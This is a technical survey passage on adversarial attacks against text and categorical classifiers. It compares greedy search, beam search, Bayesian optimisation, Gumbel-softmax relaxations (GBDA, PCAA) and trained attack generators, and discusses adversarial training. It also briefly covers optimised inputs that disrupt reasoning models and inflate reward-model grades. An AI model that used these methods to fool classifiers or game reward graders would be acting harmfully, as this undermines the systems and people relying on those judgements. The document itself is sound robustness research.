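*Discrete adversarial attacks and submodular optimization with applications to text classification* contains submodularity theorems for two kinds of simplified network. One is a convolutional classifier, which runs filters over short windows of text and keeps only each filter's largest value. Suppose one filter's largest value is 1, and changing "good" would raise it to 3 while changing "film" would raise it to 4. Changing "film" adds 3 by itself, but only 1 if "good" has already changed.

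The theorem assumes that windows do not overlap, that every filter counts in favour of the attacker's target label and that no replacement lowers a filter's value. Yang and colleagues' film-review classifier has overlapping windows, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Two small cases, neither from the paper, show that the theorem is too strong even under these assumptions. The proof covers only one-word windows, and the paper states without proof that longer windows behave the same way. In one case, a filter with a two-word window outputs zero unless its input is positive, which is a very common design. The input starts at −3, and each of two swaps adds 2. Either swap alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise it to 1, so the second swap helps only after the first.

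The other case arises when a position has several candidate replacements. Suppose the first word has two, one that raises filters A and B by 1 each and one that raises filter C by 1.5. Replacing the second word can only raise A by 1, and replacing the third can only raise B by 1. Raising the same filter twice adds nothing. The best gain is 2 from changing the first word alone, 2.5 from changing the first and either of the others, and 3.5 from changing all three. Changing the second word adds 0.5 after only the first word has changed, but 1 after the first and third have changed. The proof fails here because it subtracts the gains before choosing the best words, instead of choosing the best words for each set and then subtracting.

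The theorem holds for one-word windows with a single fixed replacement at each position, a much more restricted setting than an attack on a real classifier.

The other theorem covers a network that reads one word at a time and carries a single number forward. Its weights must be positive, and its activation function must rise more and more slowly as its input grows. The LSTM in the same paper's experiments carries 512 numbers. So the 63% guarantee does not apply to any of the classifiers in the experiments described here, and whether greedy search works on them has to be tested by experiment.

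### What ranking once gives up

Greedy Attack ranks the positions once and does not rescore them. Even if returns do diminish, this has a much weaker guarantee. Let g be the gain from the best single position. The best k positions together can gain at most k × g, since none of them is worth more than g alone and combining them does not make any of them worth more. The ranked set includes the best single position, so it gains at least g. Ranking once therefore guarantees only

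1/k

of the best possible gain, or 20% for five changes.

The bound is tight. Suppose a review has five redundant words, so that changing any one of them gains 1 and changing the rest adds nothing. Four other words gain 0.99 each, and their gains add up. If an attack can change five words, ranking once selects the five redundant ones and gains 1, while the best choice gains 4.96. A search that rescores after each pick would give the other four redundant words a score of zero after the first pick.

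Even the 1/k guarantee for Greedy Attack covers only the masking stage, not the choice of replacement words.

Rescoring the masks would add relatively few queries. After masking the best position, the attacker could mask each of the remaining 399 as well and pick the best second position. With two changes, the whole attack would take 1,799 queries instead of 1,400. This would deal with redundant words, but not with words that matter only together. In the earlier example of "excellent" and "wonderful", the first pick is arbitrary. If it happens to be one of the two words, though, the next round reveals the other, so rescoring raises the chance of success from 1 in 79,800 to 1 in 200.

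An attacker can also change several words in one step. The method in *Discrete adversarial attacks and submodular optimization with applications to text classification* takes the five words with the largest gradients, tries combinations of their replacements, keeps the best combination and repeats. On a convolutional classifier, when allowed to change up to 20% of the words, it succeeded on 45% of fake-news articles, 45% of emails and 56% of Yelp reviews. A greedy search that chose from the same candidate replacements but changed one word at a time succeeded on 28%, 25% and 45%, respectively, and took about four times as long.

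The paper attributes this to noise in the classifier's output rather than to interactions between words. The output was noisy because random parts of the classifier's network were switched off during the attack. Such noise can hide the effect of changing one word more easily than the effect of changing five.

### Search methods on the same candidates

New attacks often introduce new candidate sets, so a higher success rate may reflect looser rules for candidates rather than a better search. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of search by running several search methods on identical candidates. They attacked an LSTM and BERT-base, a 2018 language model they had fine-tuned as a classifier.

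The replacement words came from three candidate sets. The first contained neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The second came from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings down into basic units, and the third from WordNet, a dictionary database. A replacement also had to match the original word's part of speech and pass an automatic test of similarity in meaning.

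The simplest method in the comparison changes words in random order. The method most similar to Greedy Attack ranks the words once, by replacing each with a token for "unknown word", and then changes them in that order until the label flips. Rescored greedy search tries every replacement at every unchanged position, keeps the best one and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the best eight texts at each step, so a change that looks second-best at first can still end up in the final text.

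The other two methods each keep a population of 60 texts. A genetic algorithm improves a random word in each text and then combines pairs of texts, favouring the more successful ones. Particle swarm optimisation also makes random changes, but it combines each text with its best version so far and the best text in the population.

The table shows the results for BERT on Yelp reviews. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack.

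| Search method | Embedding neighbours | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9 (61) | 72.3 (279) | 53.9 (118) |
| Ranked once by masking | 33.2 (187) | 92.3 (344) | 55.3 (232) |
| Greedy with rescoring | 39.5 (810) | 93.2 (3,668) | 63.2 (1,480) |
| Beam search, eight texts | 42.7 (5,546) | 95.6 (19,810) | 67.3 (9,674) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6 (5,098) | 89.3 (11,015) | 62.1 (8,257) |
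| Particle swarm | 47.2 (20,279) | 96.6 (62,346) | 74.9 (28,971) |

The choice of candidate words affects the success rate more than the choice of search method. Switching from embedding neighbours to HowNet raises every method's success rate by more than 40 points, while the best and worst methods using the same candidates differ by at most 24 points. An attack that changes words in random order with HowNet candidates easily beats a particle swarm restricted to embedding neighbours, and uses about 1/70 as many queries.

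Rescoring adds 1 to 8 points here but uses four to eleven times as many queries. The benchmark sets no limit on the number of changed words, however. On reviews that every method attacked successfully, ranking once changed about twice as many words as rescored greedy search (6.5% of the words against 3.4% with embedding neighbours). Ranking once would probably fall further behind if an attack could change at most k words.

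Ranking by masking did much worse than rescored greedy search in one test on short film reviews, using HowNet candidates against BERT. It succeeded on 53.6% of inputs, compared with 78.6%. A ranking that also considers how much the best replacement at each position would achieve, but still fixes the order in advance, reached 73.6%. Most of the 25-point gap therefore came from using masks to judge where replacements would work, and only a small part from fixing the order. This is the weakness in the two-stage split described earlier, though the gap was far smaller in most of the other tests. The better ranking also needed nearly as many queries per success as rescored greedy search (205 compared with 214).

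Full access to the classifier helped surprisingly little. Ranking words by the size of their gradients did no better than ranking them by masking or deletion in 12 of the 15 combinations of classifier, data and candidates. The size of a gradient shows how sensitive the classifier is to a word, but not whether any available replacement would exploit that sensitivity, so the result is not evidence against the swap score.

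Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on models like BERT may be approximately submodular, and their results fit this. Beam search that kept eight texts at each step never raised the success rate by more than 6.4 points over greedy search, which keeps one. This suggests that taking the best change at each step seldom hurts the attack much. But beam search also builds its attacks from single changes, so it could miss the same combinations that greedy search misses. The typo experiment shows how much a reasonable-looking search can miss, and the benchmark has no exhaustive search to check against.

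They recommend ranking once when the text is long or queries are limited, and otherwise using beam search or a particle swarm. Particle swarms had an average success rate only 1.2 points higher than beam search and used roughly six times as many queries. The genetic algorithm was a poor choice because it used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one.

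### Predicting the classifier's response

The methods above use each classifier output mainly to compare one change with the alternatives. *Bayesian optimisation* uses all the outputs so far to predict the classifier's output on untried inputs, and chooses the next query from those predictions. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) applied it to text and protein sequences in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*.

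Their attack maximises a margin, the score of the strongest wrong label minus the score of the correct one, and succeeds once the margin reaches zero. When there are more than two labels, the stand-in discussed earlier can score a failed attack above a successful one, a flaw the margin avoids. In the news classifier example, the failed change has a negative margin (0.20 for the best rival minus 0.40 for the original topic) and the successful one has a positive margin (0.55 minus 0.45).

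The predictions come from a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. In this case the function is the margin, which is unknown except where the attacker has queried it. The process gives every untried input a predicted margin and a measure of uncertainty. Both depend on how similar that input is to the inputs already tried. Lee and colleagues define the similarity of two inputs s and s′ as

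K(s, s′) = σ² × exp(−Σ 1/βᵢ)

where the sum runs over the positions at which the two inputs differ, and σ² sets the overall scale. Each position has its own βᵢ, and a small βᵢ means that changing position i can alter the margin a great deal. The attack estimates these values from the queries made so far, so its view of which positions matter improves as it goes along. Greedy Attack forms its view once, from single masks.

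Suppose that before any query the attacker expects a margin of −3, with a standard deviation of 1, and that one changed input then returns −1. If an untried input differs from it only at a position with β = 10, the correlation between the two margins is exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. The predicted margin for the untried input is then −1.2, with a standard deviation of only 0.4. If the differing position has β = 0.5 instead, the correlation is exp(−2), or about 0.14. The prediction is then −2.7 and the standard deviation stays close to 1, so the attacker has learned almost nothing about the untried input.

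The attacker then uses a formula called an acquisition function to choose which input to query next. An input's score rises with its predicted margin and usually with its uncertainty too, since an uncertain input might turn out much better than predicted. After each query, the attacker updates the process with the result and chooses again.

### Making the predictions affordable

Fitting the process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of past queries, so doubling that number makes each fit take eight times as long. The number of queries needed to cover the set of possible inputs also grows exponentially with their length.

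Lee and colleagues handle the text's length by splitting it into blocks of consecutive positions and searching one block at a time. At first they order the blocks by how much deleting each one changes the margin, and in later rounds by the sum of 1/βᵢ over the block's positions. To limit the history, they fit the process only to a subset of the past queries that varied the current block, chosen so that the inputs differ from each other as much as possible.

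Lee and colleagues let the search change any number of positions. Once the attack has succeeded, a final stage looks for inputs that still fool the classifier with fewer changes. Greedy Attack instead fixes the maximum number of changes in advance.

They argue that this freedom is the main advantage over methods that rank once. For a 20-word sentence with ten alternatives per word, a ranked greedy search can examine at most 201 of about 7 × 10²⁰ possible inputs. Bayesian optimisation can also query only a tiny fraction of them, so the comparison slightly overstates its advantage. But it can return to a position and choose a different word there, and it can change several words in a single query. That gives it a chance of finding "excellent" and "wonderful" together if both are in the same block. If they are in different blocks, changing either one alone brings no gain, so there is no reason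 to keep the first change while searching the other block.

Lee and colleagues report that, in every experiment, the attack had a higher success rate than the earlier methods they tested, with fewer queries and fewer changed positions. The victim models ranged from LSTMs to BERT-type models. However, Bayesian optimisation has to refit the process repeatedly, whereas Greedy Attack does almost no computation between queries. The extra computation is worthwhile when queries are slow, expensive or rationed, as they often are for an attacker using a commercial service.

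### Treating changes as bets

A *multi-armed bandit* is a simpler way to learn from queries. The name refers to a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who must divide a limited number of plays between machines that have paid well and machines the gambler has barely tried. A common rule is to add a bonus to each machine's average payout and play the machine with the highest total. A machine's bonus shrinks the more often the gambler has played it.

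*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) applies this idea to categorical data in an attack called FEAT, which first narrows down the positions with orthogonal matching pursuit. This greedy method adds one feature at a time, choosing each to account for what the earlier ones leave unexplained. FEAT then treats changing one of the remaining positions as playing one machine. The paper presents the attack as fast and effective in large search spaces, and as not tied to one kind of data, since it needs no synonyms or grammar.

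A fixed classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so a change's average reward is meaningful here only because the other changes vary between trials. Averaging lets the attacker store only a few numbers per position, but it hides the effects of combinations. Changing "wonderful" earns a reward only in trials where "excellent" has also changed, so if those trials are rare, its average reward stays close to zero. A Gaussian process bases its predictions on stored full inputs, so it could in principle distinguish these trials.

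### Beliefs about the classifier and choices of input

In Bayesian optimisation, the probabilities describe what the attacker believes about the classifier. If the process gives an input a 70% chance of a positive margin, the attacker is unsure what the classifier will do on that input and can find out with one query. After querying every input, the attacker would have no uncertainty left and would not need the process.

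The distributions of G and H in the framework of Yang and colleagues instead describe the attacker's own choices. If p gives the word "good" a probability of 0.7, each draw has a 70% chance of masking it. The attacker sets this number, so no query can show it to be right or wrong, and the attacker can judge it only by how often the resulting inputs fool the classifier. Such a distribution is useful even to an attacker who knows every parameter of the classifier. That attacker can compute the response to any one input but still has to find one that fools the classifier among 20 billion.

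## Optimising a distribution in place of a single example

An attacker can also use gradients to optimise a probability distribution over changed inputs. The distribution is stored as a table with one row for each position in the input and one column for each allowed symbol. The probabilities in each row add up to 1, and sampling one symbol from each row gives a changed input. At the start, most of the probability in each row is on the original symbol. The attacker then gradually shifts it towards symbols that help to fool the classifier.

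The table works like the random replacements in Yang and colleagues' framework, but has no separate stage for choosing positions. If a row keeps its weight on the original symbol, that position stays unchanged.

### Why averaging loses nothing

Let f(x′) be the success of a changed input x′, either as 0 or 1 or as a smooth stand-in, and let πᵢ(s) be the probability of symbol s in row i. The expected success of a draw is

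F(π) = Σ f(x′) · π₁(x′₁) · π₂(x′₂) · … · π_d(x′_d)

where the sum runs over every possible changed input. The highest value of F over all tables equals the highest value of f over all single inputs. The proof takes one row at a time. With the other rows fixed, F is a weighted average of the values it would have if row i always gave the same symbol, and the weights are the probabilities in row i. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so moving all the weight in row i to the best symbol never lowers F. After the attacker has done this for every row, the table describes a single input that does at least as well as the original table did on average. In the other direction, every single input is itself a table, with probability 1 on one symbol in each row.

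Mathematicians call F the *multilinear extension* of f. The survey *Submodular Functions* (2009) defines it for the case where each item is either included or excluded, and *Efficient Informed Proposals for Discrete Distributions via Newton's Series Approximation* (2023) extends it to the case where each position can take one of several symbols. With L symbols and d positions, the sum has Lᵈ terms, so in practice attackers estimate F from random draws.

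The proof rounds the rows one after another and re-evaluates F each time. Rounding every row to its most probable symbol at once can make the attack fail. Suppose changing any one of ten words is enough to flip the label, and each row gives the original word a probability of 0.9. A random draw then succeeds 65% of the time, but rounding all the rows at once restores the original text because the original word is the most probable in each row.

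The proof still works if the budget limits every draw to k changes, because the attacker can pick the best symbol among those each row already allows. But the proof does not carry over to a limit on the average number of changes. Suppose the label flips only when two particular words both change, and the average may not exceed one change. A table that changes each of the two words independently half the time stays within the limit and succeeds in a quarter of draws, even though no input with a single change succeeds.

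### Where the gradient leads

The equality concerns the best table, and a gradient method may never find it. Take two possible changes, with probabilities p and q, and suppose the stand-in for success is 0.3 on the original input, 0.1 after either change alone and 0.9 after both. The expected value is

F = 0.3 − 0.2p − 0.2q + pq

Raising p increases F only if q is above 0.2, and raising q increases F only if p is above 0.2. Following the gradient therefore leads back to the original input from p = q = 0.1, but to the successful pair from p = q = 0.3.

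When two changes help only in combination, a greedy search that tries one change at a time rejects both. Optimising a table of probabilities can find such combinations, but the attacker has to start with enough probability on both changes without knowing which ones they are.

### Turning draws into weights

To follow the gradient of F, the attacker needs to know how a small change in a probability affects the classifier's output. This effect is hard to see from ordinary random draws, because raising the probability of "dull" from 0.10 to 0.11 usually leaves the drawn word unchanged and occasionally replaces it with a different one.

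Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and independently Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, proposed drawing a vector of weights in place of a single symbol. The weight of symbol j is

yⱼ = exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / Σₘ exp((log πₘ + gₘ)/τ)

where πⱼ is the symbol's probability and τ is a positive number known as the *temperature*. The term gⱼ is random noise, which the attacker computes as −log(−log u) from a number u drawn evenly between 0 and 1. This noise follows a Gumbel distribution, hence the name *Gumbel-softmax*. Since it does not depend on the table, the attacker can hold it fixed and calculate how each weight responds to each probability.

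Here is one draw for a row with three words.

| | good | fine | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability π | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Random number u | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Noise g | −0.19 | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| log π + g | −0.70 | −0.53 | −0.05 |
| Weights at τ = 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Weights at τ = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Weights at τ = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

"Dull" has the largest weight in this draw, despite its low probability, because it got the most noise. Its chance of having the largest weight is exactly 10% at any temperature. Maddison and colleagues prove that every word's chance of having the largest weight equals its probability in the table, so an attacker who picks the word with the largest weight in each vector samples correctly from the table.

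During optimisation, the attacker approximates a word by feeding the classifier a blend of embeddings. At temperature τ = 1, the blend is 24% "good", 29% "fine" and 47% "dull". Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to a single word's embedding, but Jang and colleagues note that the gradients then vary more from draw to draw, so they usually start at a high temperature and lower it gradually.

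The *score-function estimator* is an unbiased alternative. It multiplies the classifier's output on each real draw by the gradient of that draw's log-probability. It needs only outputs, so it would suit an attacker without access to the classifier's gradients, but it is much noisier. When Jang and colleagues trained networks with categorical variables to complete the lower half of handwritten digits, the test loss was 73.1 with the score-function estimator and 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax.

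### GBDA

Guo and colleagues applied this relaxation to text in 2021 with their Gradient-based Distributional Attack, or GBDA. Each row of the table covers the model's entire vocabulary. The attack minimises the average, over relaxed draws, of

margin loss + λ₁ · fluency penalty + λ₂ · (1 − similarity)

The margin loss is the correct label's score minus the highest wrong label's score, plus a constant κ, with a minimum of zero. It therefore stays positive until a wrong label leads by κ. The fluency penalty rises as the text becomes less probable under a language model. The similarity score uses contextual embeddings to match each original token with its closest counterpart in the changed text. The fluency and similarity terms both accept weight vectors as well as real tokens, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the whole sum. They also replace the budget k, since GBDA does not limit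 the number of changes.

Before optimisation, each original token's score is set 12 or 15 above the others on the logarithmic scale. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, a gap of 12 gives the original token a probability of 84%, so a draw replaces roughly one token in six at random. With a gap of 15, a draw replaces about one in a hundred. The choice matters because the starting table affects which combinations the gradient can detect.

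GBDA takes 100 gradient steps, each using 10 relaxed samples. It then samples up to 100 discrete texts from the optimised distribution and stops at the first one the classifier mislabels. On 1,000 AG News articles, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% and took about 20 seconds per example.

Drawing repeatedly from the table gives a higher success rate than a single draw would. If only 3% of draws fool the classifier, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 95%. A low accuracy after the attack therefore doesn't show that the optimiser found a table with high expected success, which was the stated aim.

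Repeated drawing also makes the transfer attack work. Guo and colleagues optimised the table on GPT-2 and then submitted up to 1,000 draws to BERT, using only the labels BERT returned. This reduced accuracy on AG News to 8.8%, with an average of 107 queries. BERT-Attack, an earlier search method that reads output probabilities, reduced it to 10.6% with 213 queries. However, GBDA's query count excludes the optimisation on GPT-2, and the transferred texts were less similar to the original articles than those produced by attacking BERT directly, averaging 0.69 compared with 0.82 on a scale where 1 is identical.

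Both models are old by now, and researchers mostly use GBDA as a baseline or borrow its relaxation. *SPARTA* (2025) adapts it for attacks on systems that pick out parts of an image from a written request, and notes that GBDA can replace tokens but cannot easily insert or delete them. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) keeps the weight vectors but drops the noise, because it aims to calculate how a model's output responds to small changes and does not need to draw examples. According to *SEP-Attack* (2026), the few recent transfer attacks on text all use several source models at once and have low success rates.

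### Blends that no word matches

During optimisation, the attacker may find a blend of words that fools the classifier even though none of the words does so alone. For example, a classifier might represent each word as a number, with −1 for "dull" and +1 for "bright", and change its label only when the number is close to 0. An equal blend of the two words gives 0 and changes the label, but neither word does so alone.

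The Gumbel noise partly protects against this. When two words each have probability one half, the first word's weight falls between 0.4 and 0.6 in 20% of draws at τ = 1, but in only about 2% at τ = 0.1. An attack that depends on an even blend therefore rarely works at a low temperature, even on the relaxed inputs, so optimisation is unlikely to favour it.

The attack in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) replaces fragments of words to imitate typing errors. To address the gap between blended and discrete inputs, it computes the margin loss twice at every step, once on the weighted blend of candidate fragments and once on the input obtained by rounding each row of weights to its largest entry, and minimises the sum. The blend lets the attack explore many fragments at once, and the rounded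 input lets it check whether the highest-weighted ones would work.

Later experiments on language models show how wide the gap can be. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes embeddings that reliably disrupted a model's reasoning. Replacing them with the embeddings of the nearest real tokens removed the effect every time. The paper's explanation is that the effective embeddings tolerate small shifts, but the nearest real token is further away than that.

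*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a harmless case of making a model answer in German. Twenty freely optimised vectors at the end of the prompt achieved this for 97% of prompts on one model and 93% on another, clearly better than real tokens chosen for the same objective. Because the vectors did not have to be blends of real tokens, the comparison gives a rough upper limit on what the relaxation could gain.

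An attacker can also push the table towards real tokens by penalising *entropy*, a measure of how spread out each row is. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) does this against models that grade the steps of a mathematical solution. With 100 added tokens, the average grade from one model rose from 0.237 to 0.954. The grade from a second model rose only from 0.287 to 0.352 with 50 tokens, and the grade from a third fell from 0.658 to 0.437, although the attack was meant to raise it. Adding 100 unusual tokens might itself lower a grade, so the relaxation may not be the only cause of the fall.

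### Limiting the number of changes

GBDA has no explicit budget, which is a problem for data where neither fluency nor similarity of meaning applies. Gradient attacks on tables of mixed data often avoid this problem by leaving categorical features unchanged. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that 13 of 19 such attacks were adapted from methods for images. *TabAttackBench* (2025) found only one attack that consistently changed categorical features. On a dataset with seven numerical and seven categorical features, two standard methods used against neural networks changed almost all of the numerical features and none of the categorical ones.

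The Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack, or PCAA, of Xu and colleagues is designed for categories. It looks for the table with the highest expected loss, subject to

P(more than k positions change) ≤ δ

for some small δ. By the averaging argument, this constraint does little harm. If f lies between 0 and 1, the draws that exceed the budget can add at most δ to the expected success, so the best table can't beat the best permitted input by more than δ.

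The probability in this constraint is hard to handle by gradient, so PCAA replaces it with a penalty. Let rᵢ be the probability that position i keeps its original symbol. The penalty applies once the total cross-entropy, −Σ log rᵢ, exceeds a limit ζ. Since 1 − r is never greater than −log r,

expected number of changes = Σ (1 − rᵢ) ≤ −Σ log rᵢ

Keeping the total below ζ therefore keeps the average number of changes below ζ. Xu and colleagues write that the penalty "equivalently" limits the probability of exceeding the budget. This is too strong, because a table that changes one position with certainty never exceeds a budget of one, yet its penalty is infinite because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

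The product of all the rᵢ is the probability that a draw leaves the input unchanged, so the total equals −log P(no change), although the paper does not mention this. Limiting the total to ζ therefore requires a draw to be identical to the original input with probability at least e^(−ζ).

This conflicts with the purpose of the attack, because the averaging argument shows that the best table puts all its weight on one adversarial example, and the penalty excludes such tables. For k = 5 and δ = 0.05, a limit of ζ = 2.6 is low enough to guarantee the constraint. Each position changes with the same probability that a Poisson variable with mean −log rᵢ is at least one, so the total number of changes is no more likely to exceed five than a Poisson variable with mean 2.6. But if an attack needs five particular changes, a table within this limit makes all five in at most about 1.1% of draws.

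Repeated sampling makes up for much of this. With a 1.1% chance per draw, 100 draws find the attack about two times in three. The PCAA experiments used several values of ζ, with 100 draws for each, and counted a draw as a success only if it fooled the classifier and stayed within the budget. The reported success rates therefore exclude over-budget examples, even though the penalty is loose.

### PCAA against search

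Xu and colleagues compared PCAA with four search methods on the intrusion records and gene fragments described earlier and on character-level AG News. The table below shows three of the search methods. The first tries every replacement at every position on its own, picks the k positions where the loss rises most, and then tries all combinations of replacements there. The second picks positions the same way but chooses their replacements one at a time. The third picks positions by gradient size and also chooses replacements one at a time. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent and the average running time in seconds.

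| Data and budget | All combinations | Greedy | Gradient, then greedy | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion records, k = 2 | 81.2 (2,028) | 71.3 (38.1) | 63.7 (2.0) | 80.5 (13.8) |
| Intrusion records, k = 5 | over 10 hours | 91.2 (43.2) | 82.4 (4.6) | 96.6 (14.6) |
| AG News, k = 1 | 41.2 (15.3) | 41.2 (15.3) | 32.4 (0.4) | 46.3 (16.0) |
| AG News, k = 4 | 83.1 (19,160) | 74.5 (15.7) | 67.5 (0.6) | 84.7 (17.8) |
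| Gene fragments, k = 5 | 92.6 (8.3) | 83.7 (0.9) | 80.5 (0.04) | 92.9 (3.0) |

PCAA roughly matches the success rate of trying all combinations, and its running time barely changes with k. Its success rate is 5 to 10 points higher than that of greedy search in these rows. It is also much faster than greedy search on the intrusion records, which have many possible values per position, but slightly slower on the news items and three times slower on the gene fragments.

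In the row for k = 1, PCAA beats the first method, which is odd because the first method tries every permitted input when only one change is allowed. The first method probably loses because it submits the change with the highest loss, which may not flip the label when there are four topics. PCAA tests 100 draws for success, so it can find a change with a lower loss that does flip the label. If so, part of PCAA's advantage comes from checking more inputs for success, and a search that did the same would catch up. This experiment can't confirm that, since other differences in set-up could also produce the gap.

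The greedy method in this comparison also needs more queries than the Greedy Attack of Yang and colleagues, although Xu and colleagues cite that work as its source. Greedy Attack masks each position once, which takes 20 queries on an intrusion record, while the version here tries every value at every position, which takes about 22,000. For k = 5, the totals are roughly 5,500 and 27,600 queries. Each additional change adds about two seconds to the measured time, so the original Greedy Attack would probably take around 10 seconds, less than PCAA's 14.6. Its success rate might be lower, because masking is a less accurate way to predict where replacements will work.

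### What constant time leaves out

Xu and colleagues list PCAA's computation per input as O(1), meaning that it doesn't grow with the number of positions, the number of symbols or the budget. They list greedy search's computation as growing with all three. But the constant for PCAA is the number of gradient steps multiplied by the number of relaxed draws per step. With GBDA's settings, that would be 100 × 10 = 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward runs of the classifier, while Greedy Attack needs 1,400 forward runs to make two changes in a 400-word review. PCAA also has to repeat its runs for each value of ζ tried.

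It is also unclear whether the number of steps can stay constant as inputs get longer. More rows and symbols give the optimiser more values to fit, and the analysis assumes a fixed number of steps without showing that they are enough. The measured times support the narrower claim that PCAA's running time hardly depends on the budget. Greedy Attack's running time also grows only slowly with the budget, so this advantage matters most against searches that try all combinations.

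Xu and colleagues also stress that PCAA can process inputs in batches, which is useful on modern hardware. But Greedy Attack can do something similar, because the 400 masked versions of a review do not depend on one another and can go through the classifier together.

### Training against drawn examples

Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout, since the classifier keeps changing. Xu and colleagues build a defence, PAdvT, on their attack, PCAA. For each training input, PCAA optimises a table against the current classifier and draws adversarial examples from the table. The defender then updates the classifier to label those examples correctly, and tightens or loosens the penalty depending on whether the last tables exceeded the limit ζ.

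On AG News, ordinary training gave an error rate of 8.7% with no attack and 83.1% under the search that tries all combinations. PAdvT reduced the error under attack to 50.7%, compared with 64.3% for adversarial training with HotFlip, but raised the error without an attack to 14.6%. The defence also worked against attacks other than the one it trained on, with an error rate of 45.4% under HotFlip. However, the algorithm starts from a classifier that has already had robust training, so these gains may not all come from PAdvT. The strongest attack in the test also picks its positions in advance, so a full search might find more errors.

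In the film-review experiments, which replaced words with synonyms, PAdvT was slightly worse overall than a defence called ASCC. For an LSTM under the search over all combinations, the error rate was 37.3% with PAdvT and 34.7% with ASCC. ASCC trains the classifier to withstand blends of the permitted words' embeddings. Relaxing the inputs in this way helps the defender because every real word is itself a blend, with all the weight on one word, so a classifier that no permitted blend can fool is safe against every permitted word. PAdvT lacks this protection, but it doesn't need embeddings in which similar words lie close together, and many kinds of categorical data have no such embeddings.

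A higher ζ made the film-review classifiers more robust and less accurate. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the LSTM's error rate under the search over all combinations from 41.3% to 37.8%, but raised its error rate without an attack from 16.1% to 18.4%. If the limit were strict, even ζ = 0.4 would require at least 67% of the draws to be unchanged reviews. The limit is only a penalty, so the optimiser can exceed it, and ζ is a poor guide to how many words change in the training examples.

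### Two attacks in one table

A table cannot make the word chosen at one position depend on the word chosen at another, because each row is drawn independently. Suppose a news classifier changes its label when "Los Angeles" or "San Diego" replaces "New York", but not when "Los Diego" or "San Angeles" does. A table that includes both successful attacks must give some probability to "Los" and "San" in the first row and to "Angeles" and "Diego" in the second, so it also produces the two names that fail. If each word has probability one half, half of the draws fail.

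The attacker can avoid the failures by putting all the weight on "Los Angeles", so the table does not limit an attacker who needs only one adversarial example. In a transfer attack, however, a table that produces only "Los Angeles" will fail on every draw if the second classifier recognises that name but not "San Diego". To cover both names without mixing them, the attacker needs either two tables or a distribution in which the second word depends on the first.

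## Generators trained once and used on many inputs

An attacker using GBDA or PCAA optimises a new table for every input. The attacker can instead train a generator once, on a large collection of example inputs, and then attack a new input just by running the generator.

However, a generator uses the same parameters for every review, whereas an optimised table has to suit only one. An adjustment that improves the attack on one review can therefore weaken the attack on another. Averaging the objective over inputs made no difference when every input could have its own distribution, but it matters for a generator because the attacker has to settle for parameters that work well on average.

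### Gumbel Attack step by step

Gumbel Attack, the trained generator of Yang and colleagues, consists of two networks. The position network outputs a probability for each position in the input. The replacement network outputs a probability for each candidate symbol at each position, which makes 200,000 probabilities for a 400-word review with 500 candidates per position. This is the same kind of table as before, except that a network computes it. Both networks combine a component that processes neighbouring words with one that summarises the whole text, so a word's score can depend on both.

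The attacker trains the position network first:

1. The network reads a review and outputs its probabilities. The attacker makes k relaxed draws from them with Gumbel-softmax and gives each position the largest weight it received in any draw.
2. The attacker uses these weights to blend each word's embedding with that of the padding symbol. A weight of 0.9 almost masks the word, and a weight of 0.1 leaves it almost intact.
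3. The classifier reads the blended review. The attacker computes the gradient of the logarithm of the stand-in for success and adjusts the position network to raise it. The classifier's own parameters stay fixed.

The attacker then trains the replacement network in the same way, at the k positions to which the trained position network assigns the highest probabilities. At each position, the classifier receives a weighted blend of the candidates' embeddings, and the attacker adjusts the network that supplies the weights. Neither network needs correct labels, because success depends only on whether the classifier's prediction changes.

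To attack a new review, the attacker takes the k most probable positions and writes the most probable candidate at each. This takes one run of each network and no queries, so the attacker can't tell whether the attack worked without making a query to check.

### Success, speed and transfer

Gumbel Attack succeeds much less often than Greedy Attack. In the preprint, where both attacks chose from the same 500 words, Yang and colleagues report that changing two words cut the film-review classifier's accuracy by 25% with Gumbel Attack and 75% with Greedy Attack. On the news items, Gumbel Attack cut accuracy by 46% with ten changed characters, while Greedy Attack reduced it to chance level with five. Delete-1 Score, which only masks characters, also did better than Gumbel Attack on the news items. On Yahoo! Answers, Gumbel Attack was less effective than Saliency-FGSM, a gradient method that needs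 no training.

The generator's advantage is speed. On a single GPU, it had the lowest average time per input of all the methods, even when Yang and colleagues included its training time, divided among the test inputs. Dividing the training time this way favours a generator when the test set is large, and these test sets contained 25,000 reviews, 7,600 news items and 60,000 questions.

Gumbel Attack also transferred well. Yang and colleagues trained a new convolutional network and a new LSTM on each dataset, film reviews and Yahoo! Answers, and gave them the examples built against the original classifiers. Greedy Attack did about as well on the new Yahoo! Answers classifiers as on the original, but was less effective on the new film review classifiers. Gumbel Attack remained effective on both datasets, even when the new classifier had a completely different architecture.

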